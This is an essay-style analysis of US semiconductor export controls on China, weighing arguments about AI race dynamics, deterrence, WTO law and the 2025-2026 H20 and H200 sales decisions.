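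*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, gives chip controls a narrower purpose. The aim is to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, which is in the interest of all states, including rivals. Its non-proliferation section therefore recommends that governments protect models from theft, build safeguards into them, and treat high-end AI chips rather like fissile material or the ingredients of chemical weapons. Officials would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features such as geolocation to track where each chip is.

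*Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on deterrence to restrain the superpowers. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. This complicates the lead-time argument, because rivals have more reason to attack a country the further ahead it gets. A long lead might therefore not give the country enough security to work carefully. The threat could still encourage caution by persuading the leader not to push too far ahead.

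The two strategies require some of the same equipment in practice. A government that can locate every advanced chip can use that knowledge against a terrorist group or a Chinese laboratory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which shares its name with Hendrycks's organisation, has endorsed the Chip Security Act, but its statement is mainly about smuggling to China.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical version of the claim that a longer lead permits more caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (enough precautions to rule out disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes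 a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of slightly less than s − Δ. By accepting defeat it can expect (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

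s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader takes as many precautions as this condition allows:

s = Δ / e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

A lead of 0.1 is a tenth of the speed that a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With that lead and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5 per cent. With a lead of 0.6, the safety level rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 per cent. The second team could still win by setting its own safety level just below 0.15, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff from losing is already 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

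So the model supports the intuition that a chip control that lengthens the lead should make the leader safer. But enmity matters just as much as the lead. As long as the leader falls short of full safety, halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. In the model, the two are separate and fixed, so being held back cannot change the rival's attitude. If a control raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The formula cannot show whether real controls have had this effect, but examples of enmity are easy to find. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

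Teams in the model also cannot respond by building up their own chip industry, negotiating, or inspecting a rival's precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, which counts against the hope that openness alone will make a race safer.

For the lead-time argument, though, the most important simplification is that the leader gets a payoff of 1 for a safe victory whether it wins by a day or a decade, and earns nothing extra by finishing early. It can therefore use a lead only to be more cautious. Real companies can also use one to win customers, attract investors and extend the lead further.

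### Whose lead, and how they have spent it

In the model, Δ is the distance to the nearest competitor. Anthropic's nearest competitor is usually another American company, and chip controls on China do not widen the gap between them. The size of that gap matters when a company delays training, as Anthropic did. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading American developers.

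Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of a one-to-two-year lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google. Caution therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly against other American companies, and a rule that binds all of them would reduce that disadvantage far more than another restriction on China would. Amodei's argument depends on his second step, coordination among developers in democracies, at least as much as on the chip controls.

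Developers became more cautious in 2026. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. Parekh reports that OpenAI disclosed it had paused training its most capable models in September. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

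It is hard to attribute any of this to the lead. In his September essay, Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. He had supported chip controls since at least January 2025, yet a year later he still saw room for only a modest slowdown. Fear of what the models might do seems to explain the timing better than confidence about China, although a company that thought China was close behind might have hesitated to act on that fear.

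Meanwhile, AI development kept accelerating. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross its own warning threshold. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of racing to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages other companies to go faster.

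Investors add to the pressure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, the company now has shareholders who invested for growth, and a voluntary delay lasts only as long as its managers are willing to defend it to them.

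The federal government has done even less to turn the lead into caution. President Trump's administration revoked the reporting requirement for large training runs in January 2025, and an attempt later that year would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting any federal rules in their place. Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump played down the need for regulation and said America was ahead of China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). Evidently, a lead can also be a reason to relax. In January 2026, the administration had also given up some of the chip advantage by opening the way to H200 sales in China without asking for any safety measures in return.

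The heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that slows down under it has no assurance that its competitors will too. California already has a binding law, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for January 2027, when their party takes control of both houses of Congress. Trump would still have to sign the legislation.

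## The case that the controls feed the race and weaken cooperation

Under Amodei's plan, the United States would discuss AI safety with China while still withholding the chips China most wants. Critics think withholding the chips undermines the talks. They fear that the controls push China to race harder, split the world into rival technology blocs, and give American politicians a reason not to regulate their own companies. China also says the controls break trade law. These objections rest on different evidence, and some are stronger than others.

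### How the controls look from Beijing

A security dilemma arises when one country protects itself in a way that makes another feel less safe. The second country responds in kind, the first takes the response as proof of hostility, and both end up worse off even if both wanted only safety. The problem is worst when countries can't tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. Chips are a severe case because a cluster that could help the Chinese military could also train a shopping assistant or a model for designing medicines, and a control broad enough to prevent the military use also prevents the civilian ones.

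BIS gives a military reason for the controls, but Beijing can find a wider motive in American law. The statute that authorizes the controls lists leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing among its aims. China quotes that passage in its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026). In a 2025 essay, Amodei expressed hope that a temporary lead might become lasting, which is also unlikely to reassure Chinese readers.

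In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how such suspicion can affect two countries that are each deciding whether to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They compare their own scores for the possible outcomes with the scores that advocates of racing have in mind.

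| Outcome for one country | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Under the advocates' scores, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a two-sided race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a two-sided race because haste makes catastrophes more likely, including loss of control over AI and preventive war. They also lower the score for racing alone, because a modest lead may not bring dominance and a rival that is behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

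With their scores, a country that is sure its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing. But if the rival races, the country still does better by racing too (1 instead of 0), so the scores alone do not justify restraint. Their argument also depends on the claim that a country's conduct changes what its rival expects and does. If so, a government that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one.

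Suppose, extending their example, that the danger of accidents makes racing alone worth only 2. A country that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival racing can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from restraint and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 from racing. If it raises its estimate to 60 per cent, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. The numbers are invented, but they show how a chip control could lead a cautious government to race just by making it think its rival is more likely to.

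The controls also give American officials less to fear from holding back, because a China with fewer chips is less able to race. The critics therefore need to show that the controls create more fear in Beijing than they relieve in Washington, and neither is easy to measure. Official protests are weak evidence, because governments also use them to bargain. After BIS issued its November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

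The best reply is that the controls of October 2022 cannot have started China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, because it was already under way. China set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan made domestic chips a priority. In October 2018, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. That speech may have been partly a reaction to Washington's decision six months earlier to bar American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, but the fund and the plan came before that ban. The 2022 controls did give Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia a new reason to join the drive.

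An ambition to lead in AI is also different from a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no such race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. If they were right, there was still some restraint that the controls could undermine, but nearly three years of controls had not set off the race that critics feared.

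### Blocs in place of common rules

Even if China did not feel threatened, the controls might damage the institutions that a shared limit on AI would need. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) traces this damage to the power of a few companies. It cites estimates that Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of data-centre GPUs and that TSMC accounts for 65 per cent of contract chip manufacturing. Such companies can decide who gets to build advanced AI, and trade rules barely constrain them because the rules were designed for governments. Governments have responded by taking control of the supply chain, alone or with chosen partners.

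Weymouth calls the resulting coalitions techno-blocs. Their members coordinate control over chips, computing power and other inputs, and exclude outsiders. Unlike an ordinary alliance, a techno-bloc includes companies as partners.

In the 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the Emirates gained access to leading Nvidia chips. In return they agreed to adopt American security standards and offered money and cheap energy for data centres, including a large campus in Abu Dhabi for American cloud providers and the Emirati firm G42. The deal was bilateral, and a poorer country would have had little to offer. China has its own partners, and Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 of them. He expects a hierarchy in which a few states and companies control the frontier and everyone else depends on them. A country near the bottom might well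 regard safety standards as a condition that other countries set for access to the technology.

Weymouth's own explanation partly answers this argument. He thinks international institutions were already unable to govern AI companies, so the blocs filled a gap more than they displaced working rules. The WTO, for example, never had a rule about who may train a frontier model. His explanation also fits the October 2022 controls only loosely, because BIS was targeting China, not Nvidia's market power. And a closed group can open to others, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it adopted conditions that any buyer could meet. The Emirati agreement at least made access to chips depend on how the buyer secures them, which is more than ordinary trade rules do.

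*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) makes the more sweeping claim that strategic AI, which states develop for war and intelligence, "escapes regime complexity altogether". The idea of a regime complex assumes that its institutions, however untidy, are managing a common problem. Max thinks this describes commercial AI well enough, since standards bodies, regulators and company ethics boards overlap but broadly agree on the value of transparency and accountability. In strategic AI, Max sees only opposed camps that share no norms, hide their capabilities and cannot verify each other's promises. One example Max gives is American chip controls on one side and China's self-sufficiency campaign on the other. If Max is right, the chip controls are not part of a regime complex, and another summit would not make them part of one.

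Max also argues that the 2022 controls helped create this situation. Officials redefined a commercial trade as a grave security threat, a move that scholars of international relations call securitisation. The redefinition brings secrecy and distrust, which then seem to confirm that the threat was real. It also reduces the everyday dealings through which engineers and traders get to know the other side, leaving policy to people who know it mostly in the abstract.

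This argument is conceptual, offers no new evidence, and doesn't fit chips well. The leading frontier models are commercial products that armed forces can also use, so the two kinds of AI are hard to separate in a data centre. Max predicts that cooperation on commercial AI will survive alongside unmanaged strategic competition, as trade and energy links between the European Union and Russia survived years of political crisis. That precedent is weaker now because much of the trade collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

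The Nuclear Suppliers Group is evidence against Max's claim, since it brought the United States and the Soviet Union into one institution despite their deep distrust. But both countries feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and Max's claim will hold for as long as Washington and Beijing fear each other's AI more than they fear AI itself.

### A limit that one government can lift

The members of a techno-bloc at least bargain over its terms, but many of the chip controls depend on the decisions of one government. Critics object that a limit set by one government is a form of dominance, however useful its effects. The clearest case is the November 2026 rule, which applies to companies that had no vote on it, such as a Malaysian company that rents out machines in Malaysia. According to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026), the rule requires data centres anywhere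 in the world to obtain an American licence before selling large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China and several other countries.

In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to govern conduct in another. China had raised the same point at the WTO. According to Jaffe, China counts 2,800 items on the American control list, against about 1,800 under internationally agreed arrangements, and says a trader may have to follow up to 29 steps to comply. China has an obvious interest in this argument, but so do importing countries that have no dispute with the United States.

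The objection holds even if the United States uses its power well, because a government that can set export controls alone can also reverse them alone. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule and then declined to enforce it, restricted the H20, and opened the way to sales of the much stronger H200. A Chinese negotiator therefore cannot count on a promise to ease the controls surviving the next change of policy, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to trade chips for a safety agreement.

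Defenders of the controls can reply that one government acts faster than an international group. BIS closed the A800 loophole in about a year, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, took nearly twenty years to require full inspections. No international body was ready to set a better limit in October 2022, so the practical alternative to an American limit was no limit. This is a good defence of how the controls began, but a weaker defence of leaving them to one government. Washington could publish safety conditions for easing the controls, or let an outside body judge whether a buyer has met them, and still withhold chips until then.

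### Winning first and regulating later

The race with China also gives opponents of regulation at home an argument. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained in the race does more for national security than oversight would. On this view, a country should win first and deal with the risks afterwards.

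Abiri finds the belief throughout American politics. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Abiri sees a milder version in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept the political controls on content.

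Abiri writes that American officials have rejected strict international caps on frontier models and instead backed chip controls and voluntary pacts. The controls thus let a government act on AI without limiting its own developers. They also make it seem worthwhile to cut safety rules to gain a few months. Doing so makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, and supporters of rapid development cite the controls as a reason to expect that it will. Abiri doubts it, partly because the leading American model's advantage on a public chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in the thirteen months to February 2025. That measurement is now old, and a ranking of users' preferences is a rough guide to strategic advantage.

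Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if its AI policy aims mainly at reaching AGI before anyone else. Such a country has two priorities: to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its competitors. Chip controls serve the second priority, but it is the first that harms safety. Tests for dangerous abilities have little value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them.

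But a government can adopt one priority without the other. If it withholds chips from a rival and also regulates its own laboratories, it is not racing in this sense, and Amodei now proposes roughly that combination. A chip control should weaken the case for deregulation, because a country whose rival is short of chips can be careful with less risk of falling behind.

American policy has not closely followed either logic. The Trump administration loosened both the rules for American developers and the chip controls, while California and New York passed their safety laws with the controls in force. Technology companies were also using competition with China as an argument against regulation before the controls began in October 2022. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The controls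 therefore look like a poor explanation for American deregulation. Abiri's point about substitution is harder to dismiss, since the United States has limited China's access to compute for four years and still has no binding federal limit on what an American company may train.

As an alternative to the controls, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want enforceable international agreements on safe development, but they concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing them. Chips are among the few things that a government could withhold from a country that broke such an agreement, so scrapping the controls altogether would give up a tool that may be needed to enforce it.

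### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022, two months after the first rule, China asked the United States for consultations at the WTO, the first stage of a formal dispute. Its main claims concern Articles I and XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires each member to treat every other member as well as it treats its most favoured trading partner. Article XI generally forbids limits on exports other than duties and taxes, including limits that work through licences. A system that lets a German company buy an H100 but presumes that a Chinese company should be refused a licence seems to conflict with both. Yet Jaffe considers even this part of the case uncertain, because in nearly eighty years neither the GATT's members nor WTO adjudicators have concluded that export controls breach these obligations.

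The American defence relies on Article XXI, the security exception, which allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken during war or another emergency in international relations. Unlike uranium, AI chips have no clause of their own, so controls on them have to be justified as covering military supplies or as a response to an emergency.

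Washington maintains that each WTO member alone judges whether the essential security exception applies. Most other members disagree, and so has every WTO panel to consider the question, according to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. According to the case note *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, a panel reviewing an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry a new label of origin found that the United States had not shown that the situation in Hong Kong was an emergency in international relations. Kim (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, reads the panels as confining the exception to war or a complete break in relations. The United States would struggle to meet that test with China, because the two countries' presidents meet and Washington now allows Chinese companies to apply for H200s.

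The clause on military supplies offers a stronger defence. According to *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, the United States argues that the exports would help to modernise China's military, while China replies that chips serve mainly civilian purposes and that Washington wants to preserve its technological advantage. The outcome would depend largely on how broadly a panel read the word "indirectly". Jaffe calls the whole case "a surprisingly close call" and finds support for a broad exception in the GATT's early years. In 1949, the year CoCom was founded, members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export restrictions.

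The dispute has made little progress since 2022. China has revised or extended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but Jaffe reported in 2026 that no panel had yet heard it. The US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still lists the case as pending. Winning might not help China much. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out when the dispute began that the United States could appeal any ruling to a body that cannot hear cases, because Washington has blocked the appointment of new judges.

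WTO members are no closer to agreeing on what the exception means. In March 2026, the United States asked them to agree on an authoritative interpretation in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). Trade ministers met in Cameroon later that month but did not agree on their core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

Defenders of the controls can fairly answer that governments have always restricted exports with military uses, and that trade law is a poor way to decide who should have them. A ruling for China would not by itself improve AI safety, because it would attach no safety conditions to the sales it allowed. But the security exception worked for decades because governments seldom used it. The Cato Institute describes more than seventy years of self-restraint, followed by a recent spread of trade restrictions in the name of security. If every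 WTO member can decide for itself when the exception applies, China can defend its own export restrictions on the same grounds. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would face this problem too, because it would probably need the exception to deny chips to WTO members that failed its inspections.

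## The case for selling China limited chips

Some opponents of a strict embargo accept that the United States is racing China and think that selling it chips would help the United States win. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that American companies should compete in the Chinese market within limits set by the government. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, have defended similar policies. These policies would let China buy chips somewhat weaker than the best American ones, so that Chinese developers keep using American hardware and software and Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, loses customers.

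Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips to China. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites his 2025 complaint to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to US industry". Amodei's company stands to gain from the opposite policy, so neither man's interest shows which policy is better.

### Dependence as leverage

Most AI developers who use Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and on the many tools others have built on it. CUDA is made only for Nvidia's chips, so a company that switches to Huawei has to adapt its programs, retrain its engineers and track down new bugs. The longer it stays with Nvidia, the more of this work it will face if it leaves.

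Selling chips to China also takes business from Huawei. A chip designer pays for its next chip partly with revenue from the current one, and its software improves as customers report problems. Huang told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Sacks argued in July 2025 that Washington should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could win part of it with a less capable chip.

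Limited sales appeal to anyone who wants to restrain AI because they give the United States leverage over China. The United States can threaten to stop selling chips only while China is still buying them, so a total embargo removes that threat. After an embargo, Washington can still offer to resume sales, which is the bargain Belfield and Salib have in mind, but the offer loses value as China learns to make its own chips.

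Selling chips to China gives it more computing power now in exchange for more American influence over its supply later. Suppose that Chinese developers get 100 units of computing power from domestic chips and buy another 100 from Nvidia. Washington could cut off the supplier of half their computing power. Under an embargo, Huawei would have the market to itself and, say, grow to supply 150 units. China would have less computing power, but none of it would depend on the United States.

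### From the H20 to the H200

This view became policy quickly. In March 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In April, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to send China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders already placed with suppliers.

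Huang lobbied Trump in person, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to go without them. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales.

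A group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that the reversal was "a strategic misstep". Phenomenal World describes a split between this security camp and a technology camp led by Sacks, which saw the controls as largely ineffective and therefore a loss of earnings. Selling less advanced chips would still serve the technology camp's purposes. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips, but said American companies could not miss the chance to spread their technology around the world.

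Trump took the next, much larger step in December 2025, after meeting President Xi in October. He announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China.

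| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 56,000 | 8,000 |
| Limit in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6,500 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. When a finished model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth often determines how fast the chip can work. Training depends more on processing power. The H200 has only a fifth more bandwidth than the H20 but 6.7 times the processing power, so the December decision mattered most for training.

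Members of both parties objected. According to The National's *Nvidia and Trump criticised after China H200 announcement* (2025), the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned Huang that China would copy Nvidia's technology and mass-produce it. Copying the design would be easier than manufacturing the chips, because a Chinese factory would still lack the EUV machines and other tools that TSMC's suppliers provide. The stronger objection is that the sales would give China the chips themselves.

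### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned Trump's announcement into a rule five weeks later. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are only slightly above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule lists as an example alongside the H200. The bandwidth limit also addresses the complaint by Del Sozzo and colleagues that the older thresholds ignore memory.

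Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the amount that American customers have received for use in the United States. If they have received a million H200s, China can receive up to 500,000. The introduction to the rule applies this cap to units shipped, while the regulation applies it to their combined TPP, but the result is the same when every unit has the same TPP. The cap also prevents a company from selling a chip designed only for China under this policy, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

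The cap counts American shipments from the day the product first went on sale, so several years of past purchases raise it, making it looser than it sounds. But it is also tighter in one way, because it compares China's purchases only with American purchases of the same product, and American companies also buy chips that China cannot. If American companies had a million H200s and a million B300s, their processing power would equal about 4.5 million H200s, and the 500,000 H200s allowed to China would come to 11 per cent of that.

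An exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Exporters do not have to certify separately that there is enough high-bandwidth memory, which ABC News describes as in short supply. However, the ban on delaying American orders would cover delays caused by a memory shortage.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips must not go to military or intelligence users or to weapons programmes, and the buyer must show how it will secure the chips and check who rents them. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. If the buyer is a cloud provider, it must not pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this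 would stop a company like Alibaba, which both rents out computing power and publishes models, from releasing a model trained on licensed H200s for anyone to download. BIS would find this hard to enforce, because there is no reliable way to tell from a published model which chips trained it.

Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's performance, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year under the new policy.

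### How much training power the H200s add

The effect of these sales depends on how many chips reach China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (November 2026) reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

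On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, which has the same processing power, 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That was the American reporting threshold in 2023, and the largest runs have since passed it, so 10,000 chips would not by themselves put a company at the frontier. But the chips in Hong Kong could together complete about 20 such runs in 100 days, and a buyer would need some four million H20s to do the same.

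The Hong Kong figure should be treated with some caution. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Most of the stock must therefore have been sold in another quarter or not yet sold.

Supporters of the sales can reply that American companies have more and better chips. This may reassure people who worry mainly about who is ahead, although the gap would be wider without the sales. It does not address the concern about how many developers can train dangerous models, because China could still do 20 large training runs regardless of how many American companies could do.

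### Whether a buyer that plans to leave stays dependent

Amodei rejects the dependence argument. In a January 2026 essay, which AsiaOne quotes, he wrote that China is determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another". This will take many years, and he thinks selling China chips in the meantime only gives it a boost.

In the invented example above, Amodei's claim would mean that Huawei grows to supply 150 units with or without competition from Nvidia, so selling China another 100 would leave it with 250. The case for selling therefore depends on how much the sales would slow Huawei down. History supports Amodei's view that China intended to build its own chip industry anyway, because its national chip fund dates from 2014, when Chinese companies could still buy American chips freely. The fund is weaker evidence of how fast that industry would grow. A government can pay for factories,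 but it has more trouble persuading companies to use a worse product while a better one is on sale.

Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, has compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, because it aims to hook China first and then have power over it. Lutnick weakened this plan by announcing it on television. Phenomenal World reports that his remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy H20s. Beijing later restricted purchases of the H200 too. Its reaction suggests that it takes the danger of dependence as seriously as Huang does, so he may not get the dependence he wants.

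Washington's reversals over the H20 also gave Chinese companies good reason to prepare for the next cutoff, even if they preferred Nvidia's chips.

If Washington stopped sales, even a dependent buyer would feel the pressure slowly, because the H200s already in Chinese data centres would keep running. Belfield points out that chips age quickly, so a cutoff would hurt within a few years. That might be soon enough to enforce a long-term agreement, but it would not interrupt a dangerous training run. Rented chips offer faster leverage, because a cloud company can cut a customer off at once. Yet the November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips, while the January rule lets them apply to buy some.

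To use its leverage, the government would also have to demand something in return for the chips, and the January rule sets no conditions on how safely Chinese developers work. The government could add one, which would clearly connect the dependence argument to restraint. Huang and Lutnick have mostly presented dependence as a way to keep market share and American leadership.

### Charging for a licence

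The two payments also raise a legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls, forbids fees for considering a licence application. The 15 per cent share of H20 revenue was an agreement with the companies, but critics could easily call it an export tax or a licence fee.

For the H200, the government uses a 25 per cent tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States, where the government collects the tariff before they go to China. The January rule contains nothing about payment, but it covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there, so the chips have to pass through the country. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) called the payment an export tax, which is a fair description of its economic effect.

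Taking 25 per cent of a chip's price does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. The payment is poor compensation for a sale that endangers national security, and it is unclear why a sale that poses no such danger would need a licence. The best defence of the charge is that officials can first decide which sales carry an acceptable risk and then tax those sales as trade policy. The ban on military users applies whether or not anyone pays.

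That is coherent, but the payment gives the government a financial interest in its own security decisions. A quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales over three months would be $600 million. The payment also makes the policy harder to defend abroad. Washington asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment for security reasons, and it must argue at the WTO that limits on chips protect its essential security interests. Both arguments are weaker if a seller can satisfy Washington partly by paying it.

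### Where the argument stood after the Senate hearing

In April 2026, Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He resigned in November over his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. On 17 November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang six days later.

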